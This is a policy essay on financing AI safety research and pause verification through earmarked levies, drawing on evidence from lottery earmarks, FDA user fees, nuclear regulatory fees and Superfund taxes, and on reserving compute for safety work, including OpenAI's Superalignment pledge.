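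A ministry can't withdraw general money that it never planned to spend. If the government had planned only $50 million for research, a $200 million levy would have to raise the total by at least $150 million, or 75 cents per dollar. Earmarks should therefore work better for new programmes than for old ones, which is encouraging for AI preparation. But this protection weakens over time as the programme grows, because the ministry can use the levy for increases that it would otherwise have had to fund from general money, without any cut appearing in the accounts.

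The theory also assumes that an earmark doesn't change what legislators want. Pantuosco, Seyfried and Stonebraker (2007), in *The Impact of Lotteries on State Education Expenditures*, describe two ways it might. Legislators may leave schools' general funding in place, or even add to it, because they expect voters to punish them if school budgets don't rise after an "education lottery" starts. Or voters may assume the lottery has taken care of the schools and stop asking for school funding, which makes it easier to move general funding elsewhere.

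### The flypaper effect

Researchers usually find that some of the money stays, which they call the flypaper effect because money sticks where it hits. The name comes from research on grants between governments. *Dedicating Tax Revenue* (Crowley and Hoffer, 2012) reports that most estimates put extra spending at 30 to 70 cents of each dollar, with a median of about 45 cents. Theory predicts less extra spending, because a state should treat a federal grant like any other rise in its residents' income and pass most of it on as lower taxes.

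State lotteries are a good way to study earmarks because many American states started one, but only some reserved the profits for education. Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, followed the 38 states with lotteries over time, 16 of which earmarked profits for primary and secondary schools. In those 16 states, 50 to 70 cents of each earmarked dollar reached local school districts, compared with about 30 cents of each dollar of profit in states where the money went into the general fund. The earmark therefore seems to have added 20 to 40 cents per dollar.

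The main threat to this result is that states chose whether to earmark. A state whose voters care a great deal about schools might earmark its lottery revenue and also raise its school budget for reasons unrelated to the earmark. The estimates also depend on how the analysis is done. *Economic Analysis of State Lotteries in the United States*, a University of Maryland dissertation that Evans supervised, used the same 38 states and put the figures at 60 to 80 cents with an earmark and about 50 cents without one, a difference of only 10 to 30 cents. Novarro (2002), in *Does Earmarking Matter?*, estimated the difference at 36 cents.

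### Studies that found little or no effect

Charles Spindler's 1995 study compared school spending in seven states before and after they introduced education lotteries. Later researchers disagree about what it showed. Pantuosco and colleagues describe the results as mixed, with lottery money replacing other funds in New Hampshire and Michigan but largely adding to them in Ohio. Jones (2013), in *Education's gambling problem*, reports that Spindler found complete replacement. Thomas Garrett's 2001 study of Ohio found no increase in education spending. Before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence either way, because a recession or a new governor could also change school budgets around the time a lottery starts.

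Pantuosco and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing 12 lottery states within regional groups, each of which included states that earmarked profits for schools and states that did not. They studied yearly growth in spending from 1984 to 2001. Faster growth in lottery revenue went with significantly faster growth in school spending only in states that had not earmarked the money. In Ohio, Michigan and Missouri, which had earmarked lottery money for schools, universities seem to have gained most.

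The sample is too small to show that earmarking backfires, even though the estimated effect was 0.07 in the earmarking states and 0.14 in the others. The gap is only slightly larger than its margin of statistical error (about 0.06), so it could easily be chance. The earmarking group also includes Missouri, which didn't earmark its lottery for schools until 1994.

Jones compared changes in revenue and spending from 1989 to 2008 in the 12 states that introduced education lotteries during that period with changes in the other 38. State revenue rose by about 3 percent after a lottery began. Education spending did not rise significantly, while other spending rose by 5.6 percent.

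This result rules out little, as a rough calculation shows. In Jones's data, states spent an average of about $1,500 a person on education, and lotteries raised an average of nearly $500 million a year, or about $80 a person in a state of six million. Even if every lottery dollar had been added to education budgets, spending would have risen by only about 5 percent. Jones estimates a fall of 0.9 percent, with a margin of about 6 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a rise of 2 or 3 percent, which is roughly what adding half the lottery money would have produced. The 5.6 percent rise in other spending also amounts to at least $150 a person, far more than the lotteries raised, which suggests that something else was increasing budgets in those states.

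Jones also found that donations to education charities fell by about 8 percent after a state introduced an education lottery. The charities had not cut back their fundraising, so donors had probably heard about the lottery and decided that schools needed their money less. Philanthropists fund a good deal of AI safety research, and some of them might also give less after a well-publicised levy.

### Why the results differ

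Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Jones also found a positive effect when he looked only at primary and secondary schools in the earlier years that Evans and Zhang had covered, but total education spending still did not rise significantly. States may have moved money between schools and universities.

Bell, Wehde and Wiens-Strucky (2020), in *Supplement or Supplant?*, found a shift of this kind within higher education. They studied all 50 states from 1990 to 2009, 25 of which had earmarked lottery money for universities or their students. Earmarking was associated with a 5 percent rise in university funding and a 135 percent rise in scholarships for good grades, but a fall of about 12 percent in aid for poorer students. The researchers suggest in Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue* that legislators may have been responding to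 affluent voters. States chose when to adopt these policies, so the earmark may not have caused all of the change. Still, total funding can rise while funding falls where it is most needed. An AI safety levy could similarly pay for a prestigious new institute while the government cut funding for routine testing.

Studies of other taxes mostly find smaller effects on spending than the best lottery studies do, but their methods are weaker. *The Effect of Earmarked Revenues On the Level and Composition of Expenditures* (Dye and McGuire, 1992) examines state spending on schools, highways and local government from 1984 to 1988 and reports that an extra earmarked dollar raised spending by much less than a dollar or not at all. Five years is a short period, and states that earmark heavily may differ from others in ways that also affect their budgets.

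Crowley and Hoffer used data from 49 states, but for only three years: 1988, 1993 and 2005. They found no significant effect of earmarked fuel taxes on highway spending. They estimated 26 cents of extra spending per earmarked dollar, with a margin of error that included both zero and 60 cents. They also estimated that each dollar of alcohol tax earmarked for education was associated with more than $15 of extra education spending. No earmark could plausibly have that effect, so the estimate probably reflects other differences between states. They cite a 2009 study by Todd Nesbit and Steven Kreft in which highway spending rose by about a dollar for each earmarked dollar.

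The lottery panel studies deserve the most weight because they follow the same states over time and compare earmarked money with similar unrestricted money. They suggest that about half of an earmarked dollar reaches its purpose and that less than half is due to the earmark. If half of each dollar reaches AI research, a government that needs $200 million of extra research would have to raise $400 million or stop the levy from displacing existing research funding.

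### The case for and against hypothecation

Buchanan (1963), in *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes*, defended earmarking as a way to give voters more choice. A single general budget is something like a shop that sells goods only in fixed bundles, so a voter who wants more policing but no more parks has to accept more of both or neither. If each service has its own tax, voters can decide separately how much of each they want and see what it costs.

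The argument depends on the tax determining how much the government spends on the service. If general revenue also funds the police, voters who approve a higher police tax may end up paying for parks. A new AI levy might meet Buchanan's condition if it were the only source of money for an inspection system, but not if it went to a research agency that already had a budget.

In discussing a tax for Britain's health service, Mitha (2018) makes the simpler political argument that people are more willing to pay a new tax when they know what it is for.

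Finance ministries usually oppose earmarking. Patricia Hewitt, a British Treasury minister, told Parliament that the government generally set its spending "according to need rather than the source of the revenue" (Hansard 1998). A tax on vehicles might raise a lot in a year when roads need little work, and too little after a bad winter. If the law reserves the money for roads, the ministry can't move a surplus to a hospital. Mitha adds that earmarking can encourage waste and harm services that the public notices less.

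Britain's Road Fund, set up in 1921, shows how both arguments can fail. Taxes on vehicles were supposed to pay for roads, but the fund had money left over every year, while general and local taxes covered most of the cost of building and maintaining them. In 1926, Winston Churchill, as Chancellor, took a third of the payments for other purposes, according to WordDisk's *Road Fund*. He had objected that motorists would soon claim "the moral ownership of the roads" they had paid for. The government abandoned the earmark in 1937, and *Road taxes, road user charges and earmarking* concludes that it was an unsuccessful way to finance roads.

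Another Chancellor, George Osborne, promised in 2015 to once again spend all of England's vehicle tax on roads. Highways Magazine calculated that the Treasury later kept about £2.2 billion of the £28.8 billion that should have gone to roads.

Churchill's worry about ownership applies strongly to AI companies. If their levy paid for all the inspectors, they could claim a say in how the inspectors worked. Funding some of the inspectors from general revenue would weaken that claim, but the finance ministry could then withdraw that part of the money.

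### Maintenance-of-effort rules

A maintenance-of-effort rule sets a minimum for a government's own spending and is meant to prevent displacement. The US government attaches such rules to many of its grants to states. In 1980, GAO's *Proposed Changes In Federal Matching And Maintenance Of Effort Requirements* found that most of these rules were too weak to stop states from replacing their own money with federal money.

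Some of the rules required a state to keep spending at least what it had spent in an earlier year, often without adjusting that amount for inflation. If prices rise by 4 percent a year, a floor of $300 million is worth about $203 million in the original prices after ten years. The state can cut its real spending by about a third without breaking the rule.

Other rules barred states from using federal money for anything they would otherwise have paid for themselves. These rules were closer to what Congress wanted, but to enforce them, an agency had to prove what the state would have done without the grant. Many agencies didn't try, and GAO recommended abolishing the rules. Lottery earmarks had the same problem. A study quoted by Education Week (1987) called such guarantees "usually ineffective", because inflation pushes school budgets up every year and nobody can tell whether the lottery has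 added anything.

States can also meet a spending rule by counting other people's spending. Under the 1996 welfare law, a state must keep spending part of what it used to spend on poor families. Some states began to count charities' spending towards this minimum, including spending on services the charities already provided. Three states did so in fiscal year 2007 and 13 in 2011, according to GAO's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2012), and GAO counted 16 in 2015. Some states also counted volunteers' hours, according to the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. The federal government proposed in the Federal Register (2023) to exclude such contributions. A government could meet a rule on AI research spending in the same way, by counting AI companies' own safety budgets, including any ordinary computing they had relabelled as safety work.

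A rule that requires states to maintain their past spending is useless if that spending was low. GAO found that between 2016 and 2018, states reported anywhere from $0 to more than $25 million of their own spending under such a rule for home visits to families with young children. The rule requires nothing of a state that starts at zero. Much of AI preparation also has no established budget, so a law would have to set the minimum as a specific sum.

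Stricter rules can also do harm. A state in a real fiscal crisis may have to cut everything, and taking away its whole grant would make the crisis worse. GAO preferred to reduce the grant by the same percentage as the state's own cut. But under that rule, a state that spends $100 million of its own and receives a $50 million grant could still gain by cutting. A 10 percent cut would save it $10 million and lose it only $5 million of the grant. Losing the whole $50 million would deter it much more.

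A floor also shifts cuts to other services. *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy* (Jaag, 2026) analyses this for governments that receive gifts for particular services, and the reasoning would also apply to levy money. Suppose a government divides its budget in fixed proportions, with $100 million for AI testing, $100 million for computer security and $800 million for everything else. Donors then give $90 million for testing and $5 million for security. If the government can move its own money freely, it keeps the old proportions, and security ends up with $109.5 million.

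If a rule forbids the government to cut its own spending on either service, testing gets $190 million. Security gets only $105 million, because it no longer shares in the large gift for testing. Jaag proves that in a case like this, any such rule that changes the budget leaves security worse off than no rule would. The loss may be worth accepting if testing matters more, but the security agency would probably oppose the rule.

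### Drug fees that depend on the ordinary budget

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to speed up its reviews of new medicines. Congress intended the fees to supplement the agency's ordinary funding, not replace it, as Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* explains. It therefore made the right to collect them depend on that funding. The FDA's report for fiscal year 1998 lists three conditions, known as triggers:

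- Congress must give the agency as a whole more than it received in 1997, adjusted for inflation and not counting fees.
- The annual budget law must specify the amount of fee revenue.
- The agency must spend at least as much ordinary money on drug reviews as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation.

With only the agency-wide minimum, managers could move ordinary money from drug reviews to food inspection and replace it with the fees. The minimum for drug reviews prevents this, though managers then have to cut elsewhere when the budget is tight.

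The penalty is much larger than the saving. If the agency-wide minimum is $309 million and the fees bring in $200 million, a committee that votes $308 million saves $1 million but costs the agency all $200 million in fees. The penalty applies without anyone having to go to court or prove what Congress would otherwise have spent.

In 1997 President Clinton's budget relied on $132 million of new FDA fees that Congress seemed unlikely to approve. Carl Feldbaum, head of the biotechnology industry's trade association, warned that the resulting gap in the agency's budget could threaten the existing drug fees, according to BioCentury's *User fee cookie jar* (1997). The Tan Sheet's *Senate Labor to work for full FDA funding* reports that the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the FDA promised to work for full funding. The triggers had given fee-paying companies a reason to defend the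 agency's ordinary budget as well.

Congress can get around the triggers by cutting funding no further than the minimum. The FDA reported that in fiscal year 2007 the agency-wide minimum was still the 1997 budget plus inflation. Suppose an agency started with $300 million, and inflation has raised its minimum to $390 million. If Congress has meanwhile increased the agency's funding to $600 million to keep up with a growing workload, Congress can cut $210 million and the agency can still collect every fee. A minimum that rose with the workload would prevent this, but legislators would have to agree on how to measure the workload. Congress can also change the formula whenever it renews the law.

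The larger problem for an AI levy is that AI companies might be glad to stop paying for safety research, whereas drug companies want quick reviews and would be hurt by losing the fee system. A trigger that cancelled the levy when the research agency's ordinary funding fell below the minimum would reward AI companies for lobbying against that funding. The law could avoid this by continuing to charge the companies after such a cut, but sending the money to an independent research foundation that the finance ministry doesn't control.

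## What to tax when frontier training has stopped

A tax on training raises little money during a pause that works, because there is little training left to tax. Suppose an industry has $100 billion in yearly revenue and spends $20 billion on training. A 5 percent levy on training costs and a 1 percent levy on revenue each raise $1 billion. If a pause then cuts training spending by 90 percent while sales hold steady, the revenue levy still raises $1 billion, but the training levy raises only $100 million. To make up the loss, the government would have to increase the training levy to 50 percent.

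Revenue could rise as many businesses learn to use existing models, or it could fall because companies selling models that no longer improve might have to compete on price. If revenue fell by 10 percent a year, the revenue levy would raise about $590 million after five years, still nearly six times as much as the training levy. The companies would also be saving $18 billion a year on training, so most of them could afford to pay.

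A government could also tax training before the pause and save the money. Three years of the training levy would raise $3 billion, enough to spend $300 million a year for a decade. This works only if the levy starts years before the pause and later legislatures can't block or divert the savings, as legislatures did with the Nuclear Waste Fund and the tobacco money.

### Seven levy bases compared

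*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) catalogues options for American governments, from data centre water fees to a tax on robotaxis, without recommending any one of them. Training is not one of its six categories. The table compares seven possible levy bases, meaning the activities or assets a government could tax.

| Levy base | Yield during a pause | Ease of measurement | Likely avoidance | Who bears the cost |
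|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Collapses | Fair: officials can count chips and hours, but training and use overlap | Relabelling training as use, or training abroad | Developers and their investors |
| Tokens (units of model use) | Fairly steady | Fair: companies count tokens, but tokens have no standard size | Longer tokens, or privately run models | Mostly AI users |
| Chip sales | Falls sharply | Good: few companies make advanced chips | Buying or renting chips abroad | Data centre owners and their customers |
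| Data centre electricity | Fairly steady | Good: meters record it | Unmetered generators, or moving abroad | All data centre customers |
| Company revenue | Fairly steady | Good for companies that sell only AI | Hiding AI sales inside other products | AI users and shareholders |
| Equity stakes | Depends on dividends and share prices | Good for listed companies, poor for private ones | Restructuring or moving the company | Existing shareholders |
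| Licence fees | Steady while licence holders can pay | Very good | Giving up the licence | Licence holders and their customers |

A training levy also gives developers a reason to train less, which would help with pacing before a pause. During the pause, however, a research institute that depended on the levy would recover its budget only when training resumed. If the institute also had to decide whether to certify that resuming was safe, it would have a strong financial reason to do so.

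A revenue levy creates less of a conflict, because companies can go on selling existing models without breaking the pause. The institute would still gain from better models that sold more, but it could survive without them. Companies would try to count less of their revenue as AI revenue. For example, a company that sells office software with an AI assistant for $30 a month could claim that the assistant accounts for only $2.

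Revenue from a levy on chip sales would depend heavily on data centres expanding. Suppose they run 5 million AI chips, and each year they replace 1 million and add 2 million. If they stop expanding, yearly sales fall from 3 million chips to 1 million, and the levy loses two-thirds of its revenue even though 5 million chips are still running. The levy would also give the government a financial interest in higher chip sales, and more chips would make it easier to cheat on the pause. But collecting the levy would produce a record of who buys chips, which inspectors need anyway.

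### Taxes on AI use

The most developed proposal to tax AI use is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Greg Casar introduced on 6 August with two other Democrats. Casar argued in The American Prospect that AI companies already track usage in tokens, the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes, because they bill their largest customers that way.

The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubts that governments can define a token well enough to tax it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). His doubt is reasonable because each developer decides how its software divides text into tokens. A company could halve its bill under a fixed tax per token by doubling the average length of its tokens.

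The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a tax of that kind, at less than 50 cents per million tokens. At the full 50 cents, the government would need 2 quadrillion taxable tokens a year to raise $1 billion. The tax would also raise prices by a larger percentage as AI became cheaper, from 5 percent at $10 per million tokens to 50 percent at $1. Digital Today reports that Cuban would exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own devices. The exemption would protect hobbyists and small developers, but it would also give businesses a reason to switch to the models that inspectors would find hardest to monitor during a pause.

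Casar's bill deals with some of these problems. Companies would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, so changing the size of a token would gain them little. PolicyRisk puts the starting rates at about 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for transactions. The bill also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that deploys one would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). That closes part of the gap Cuban would leave, but tax officials would have to determine why a company had adopted a model.

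The tax rate would rise with the unemployment rate. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the bill, notes that the tax will raise little if AI doesn't replace many workers. This design makes sense for a jobs programme, which needs less money when more people have jobs. But it would be a poor way to fund safety research, because a pause that prevented mass unemployment would also keep the tax rate low.

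### Taxes on data centres and shares

A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, ten times the rate of the old nuclear waste fee. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. That implies about 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would owe about $8.8 million.

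Much of this revenue would probably survive a pause, because companies could use their training hardware to serve customers instead. If training had used a fifth of the taxed electricity, and 90 percent of that use stopped and nothing replaced it, revenue would fall by 18 percent. But the tax would also fall on data centres that store bank records or stream films, whose owners could fairly ask why they were paying for AI safety. Whoever receives the money would also have a reason to hope that payers don't save power, even though the tax encourages them to.

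Senator Ron Wyden has proposed taxing the gross receipts of companies that operate American data centres. He and Senator Mark Warner also want to stop data centre owners from using a tax break that lets businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, warns that ending the break could drive investment overseas. During a pause, that shift would put more chips beyond the reach of American inspectors.

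Ending the break would also bring in money at the wrong time. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of equipment and pays tax at 21 percent. With the break, it saves $2.1 billion of tax in the first year. Without it, the company saves $420 million a year for five years, assuming equal deductions. Ending the break therefore leaves the Treasury $1.68 billion better off in the first year and $420 million worse off in each of the next four. While companies keep building, gains on new equipment can cover the losses on old equipment, but a pause that stops construction would leave only the losses.

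U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's June bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would take shares instead of cash. Any company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts would have to issue new shares until the government held half the company. A company with 1 billion shares would issue another billion, halving the existing owners' stake. An independent commission would vote the government's shares, and Congress could appropriate 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs.

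If the fund's shares were worth $500 billion, 5 percent would be $25 billion, or $12.5 billion if a pause halved their price. The fund might not pay out even that much, because under the bill no payout can force it to sell shares. The cash would have to come mainly from dividends, which a fast-growing company may not pay. Congress would also have to vote for each year's payout.

Half-ownership would give the government a very large financial interest in ending a pause. The bill directs the commission to promote public safety and worker welfare, and protects its board representatives when those goals conflict with profit. With half the votes, the government could also press a company to do safety work without passing another law. But Congress would still be tempted to end the pause, because it would be spending the payouts.

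### Fees from a shrinking nuclear industry

A licence fee can keep raising the same amount if the government sets the total first and then divides it among the licence holders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fees work this way, rising and falling with its budget. The commission charges companies by the hour for specific jobs such as reviewing an application, and recovers most of the rest of its budget through annual fees. Operating reactors split their share of the annual fees equally, whatever their sales.

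The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Revision of Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021) shows how two reactor closures affected the fees for the remaining reactors. The number of reactors fell from 95 to 93, but the total they owed rose from $439.0 million to $441.7 million. Each reactor's annual fee went up from $4.621 million to $4.749 million. The fee would have been about $4.65 million if 95 reactors had shared the new total, so the drop in reactors accounts for roughly $100,000 of the $128,000 increase.

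Closures mattered much less in 2014, when the combined fee per reactor rose from $4.39 million to $5.22 million. The loss of two reactors at San Onofre in California accounts for only about $100,000 of that increase. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) also cited new safety work after the Fukushima disaster and a drop in hourly charges, partly because companies had delayed applications for new reactors. Annual fees rose to make up the difference. An AI regulator would need the same arrangement in a pause, because developers would stop submitting new models for testing but inspectors would still have to watch the data centres.

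The nuclear industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), called the 2014 proposal "unjustified" when the number of reactors was falling, and attacked the regulator's overheads and staffing, according to Power Magazine's *NEI*. AI companies would probably similarly ask why they should pay for more inspectors when frontier training has stopped.

Congress has since capped the annual fee per reactor at its 2015 level plus inflation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the fee at $5.554 million for each of 95 reactors, against a cap of $6.537 million. If the total collected stayed the same, the fee would hit the cap once the number of reactors fell to 80. The statute, as published by FindLaw, lets the regulator waive the cap for a year by telling Congress that the cap may compromise safety or security.

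These closures were a mild test, since the number of reactors fell by only 9 percent between 2013 and 2021 and the remaining owners kept selling electricity. Frontier AI has far fewer companies. If five companies split the cost of a $500 million inspectorate equally, each would pay $100 million. If two gave up their licences, the other three would pay $167 million each, which might persuade a third company to leave. Charging in proportion to revenue would protect the smaller companies. Requiring companies to keep paying while they own large chip clusters, even after they give up their licences, would make leaving less attractive.

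### The Superfund taxes

Congress used another way to keep a levy base for Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. The 1980 law taxed crude oil and 42 basic chemicals, whether or not the companies paying had polluted anything. A tax on dumping waste would have raised less as companies stopped dumping. Congress later added a tax on imported chemical products and a small tax on large companies' income. Taxes supplied 68 percent of the fund's revenue between 1980 and 1995, according to Proskauer's *A Newish Chemical Excise Tax Effective July 2022*.

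Companies were still producing oil and chemicals in 1995, but the Superfund taxes had an expiry date, and Congress let them lapse at the end of that year. The programme had spent the last of the tax money by the end of fiscal year 2003 (Congressional Research Service, *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund*, 2025). General taxes then supplied most of its budget. When Congress voted extra money in 2021, 49 sites were waiting for funds to start construction.

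Congress brought back the chemical tax in July 2022, at twice the old rates, and the oil tax in January 2023. The oil tax rose from 9.7 to 16.4 cents a barrel, now increases with inflation and has no end date. The chemical tax expires at the end of 2031 unless Congress renews it. An AI levy with a fixed term could expire before the pause ended, even if its tax base was sound.

The restored taxes raised about $1.2 billion for fiscal year 2024, less than half of the $2.5 billion forecast. *Superfund tax shortfall* (Bogardus and Borst, 2024) reports that the oil tax reached 85 percent of its forecast, but the chemical tax reached only 28 percent. One possible reason is that barrels are easy to count, whereas importers have to find out which taxable chemicals went into a product. A trade association for chemical distributors complained of complicated, unfinished rules and suggested that some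 companies had stopped importing certain products. The Treasury replied that forecasts for new taxes are often wrong. A token tax would probably have similar trouble in its first years, so a safety programme shouldn't commit all of the forecast revenue in advance.

The EPA, which runs Superfund, can spend the new tax money without a further vote in Congress, an advantage the Nuclear Waste Fund never had. But Congress could still cut the programme's other funding. In 2024 it reduced Superfund's ordinary appropriation by $744.5 million, and the EPA used the tax receipts partly to fill the gap. The agency released $696.2 million of tax money that year, less than the cut. According to the EPA (2025), the taxes were originally supposed to add to the ordinary appropriation.

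### What the AI taxes would fund

Most of the American proposals would spend the money on workers or on the public generally:

- Casar's bill would pay for a new agency that creates jobs in fields such as child care, housing and scientific research, plus $20 million a year for labour statistics on AI.
- Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would create a temporary fund to help workers and employers adjust, with a charge tied to AI infrastructure.
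- Wyden's first priority is direct aid to people whom AI harms economically.
- Salinas would allow spending on public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste and infrastructure.
- Sanders would use the wealth fund for direct payments and for services such as health care and education.

None of these sponsors says the money is meant for AI safety research or verification. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likewise suggests that "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund income support for workers if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. The essay also calls for compulsory outside testing of powerful models for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, but proposes no levy to pay the testers.

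Helping displaced workers is a legitimate part of preparing for AI, and these taxes could raise far more than safety research needs. If a jobs levy raised $20 billion a year, 5 percent of it would provide $1 billion for research and inspection. Unions and local governments would have a reason to defend the levy, which they would not have if it funded only researchers. The law would have to set the research share, though, because in a bad year legislators would find it much easier to cut funding for a laboratory than for a jobs programme.

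### The case for general taxation

Many tax experts would rather not have a special AI tax. Leddy quotes Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, who expect such a tax to slow AI adoption without raising enough to solve the government's debt problems. They prefer broader changes to capital taxes. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants to reform capital gains and corporate taxes, and the Tax Foundation favours taxing profits without singling out AI investment.

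The objection is even stronger for a small safety programme. The US government collects roughly $5 trillion a year, so a $1 billion programme would need about 0.02 percent of that. If general revenue funded it, nobody would have to define a token or decide how much of an office subscription is AI. General tax receipts fall in a recession, but they wouldn't collapse because training had stopped. Superfund kept operating on general revenue for nearly two decades after its tax money ran out.

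Superfund's backlog of unfunded sites is the main reason for caution. Steady tax receipts did not guarantee a sufficient budget, because the clean-up programme had to compete for them every year. Permanent funding from general revenue would avoid that competition, but Congress would normally have to find matching savings. A levy that raised $10 billion over ten years could cover $10 billion of preparation, but repealing it would leave a gap. Susan Bodine, who ran the EPA's waste office under President George W. Bush, said of Superfund that without the taxes, budget committees would have to take money from other programmes.

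A government can combine the two by guaranteeing the safety programme a fixed sum from general revenue and using the levy to repay the Treasury. If the levy raised $600 million instead of the expected $1 billion, the Treasury would cover the $400 million shortfall without cutting the programme's funding. The Treasury would dislike carrying this risk, but it would have its own reason to choose a levy base that keeps raising money during the pause.

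## Computing power reserved for safety research

A fund could pay out in full every year and still leave safety researchers short of compute, the processing capacity they need to train and run AI models. Some safety research needs little compute, but much alignment work needs a great deal. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI planned to deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods would catch them. It also wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute.

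The sums are far larger than most research budgets. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, five percent of which is $2.5 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

How much of this capacity a pause would free depends on what it bans. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. By that estimate, a ban on final training runs alone would have freed about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, while a ban that also covered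 experiments aimed at stronger models would have freed much more.

Companies would have little reason to give the compute freed by a pause to safety researchers when they could use it to serve paying customers, so a promise or a law would have to reserve it.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend, over four years, "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team for this called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

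OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured "to date", which was much less than a fifth of its future compute. Epoch AI reports that the company's data centre capacity roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023, kept 20 of them for alignment, and tripled its total every year, those 20 units would be under 7 percent of the total after one year and about 2 percent after two.

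The timing was also unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody had told the team how to calculate its share. The promise could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or even 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It had an ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between budget meetings. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at around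 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But when Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That same month, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left.

Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. One said it had existed from the start. Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute, and he never returned to work after the dispute. Because the team had a short budget cycle and only one powerful defender, it was more exposed to cuts than most programmes that depend on annual appropriations.

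In the summer of 2024, five senators sent OpenAI a letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. They asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20 percent of its compute to safety research, and what share it was dedicating if it did not plan to meet that figure. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The company added that the promise had always covered safety efforts across the company, not one team.

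OpenAI has a point about the team, because in its 2023 announcement it called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. But it reserved the compute for aligning superintelligence, and said the new team's work would add to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If all safety work counts, OpenAI could meet much of its promise with compute it was already using.

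The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has kept the promise. Outsiders cannot check this because the company never published a schedule or a total in units of compute, and it did not name anyone to certify compliance.

### What companies disclose now

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to see how AI companies divide their compute. The clearest figure so far is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That share excludes the compute that serves customers. If research were half of Anthropic's total compute, safety work would have used about 3 percent of the total. A single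 week may also be unrepresentative, but Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

Disclosure is getting worse across the industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a company transparency index whose average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what companies reveal about compute.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* looked for indirect evidence by using an AI model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. This can show what the companies publish about, but a paper that used one chip for a week counts as much as one that used thousands. Companies also keep much of their work on frontier models secret, so the safety share of their publications is probably higher than the safety share of their compute.

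### The publication rule

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed turning this kind of promise into law. AI companies would have to use minimum shares of their compute for serving outside customers and for safety research, for example 70 percent and 25 percent. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Outside auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the shares.

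The customer share lets companies keep earning money. It also makes a simple pause possible, because a company that must use all its compute for outside customers has none left for training. The AI Futures Project would also like a pause to include a minimum amount of compute for safety research, but warns that this is harder to enforce.

Regulators would have to decide what counts as safety research, which is difficult because much research improves both safety and capability, and companies know more about their experiments than regulators do. Under the proposal, regulators would mostly avoid this decision by requiring companies to publish the code and results of everything they ran on the reserved compute.

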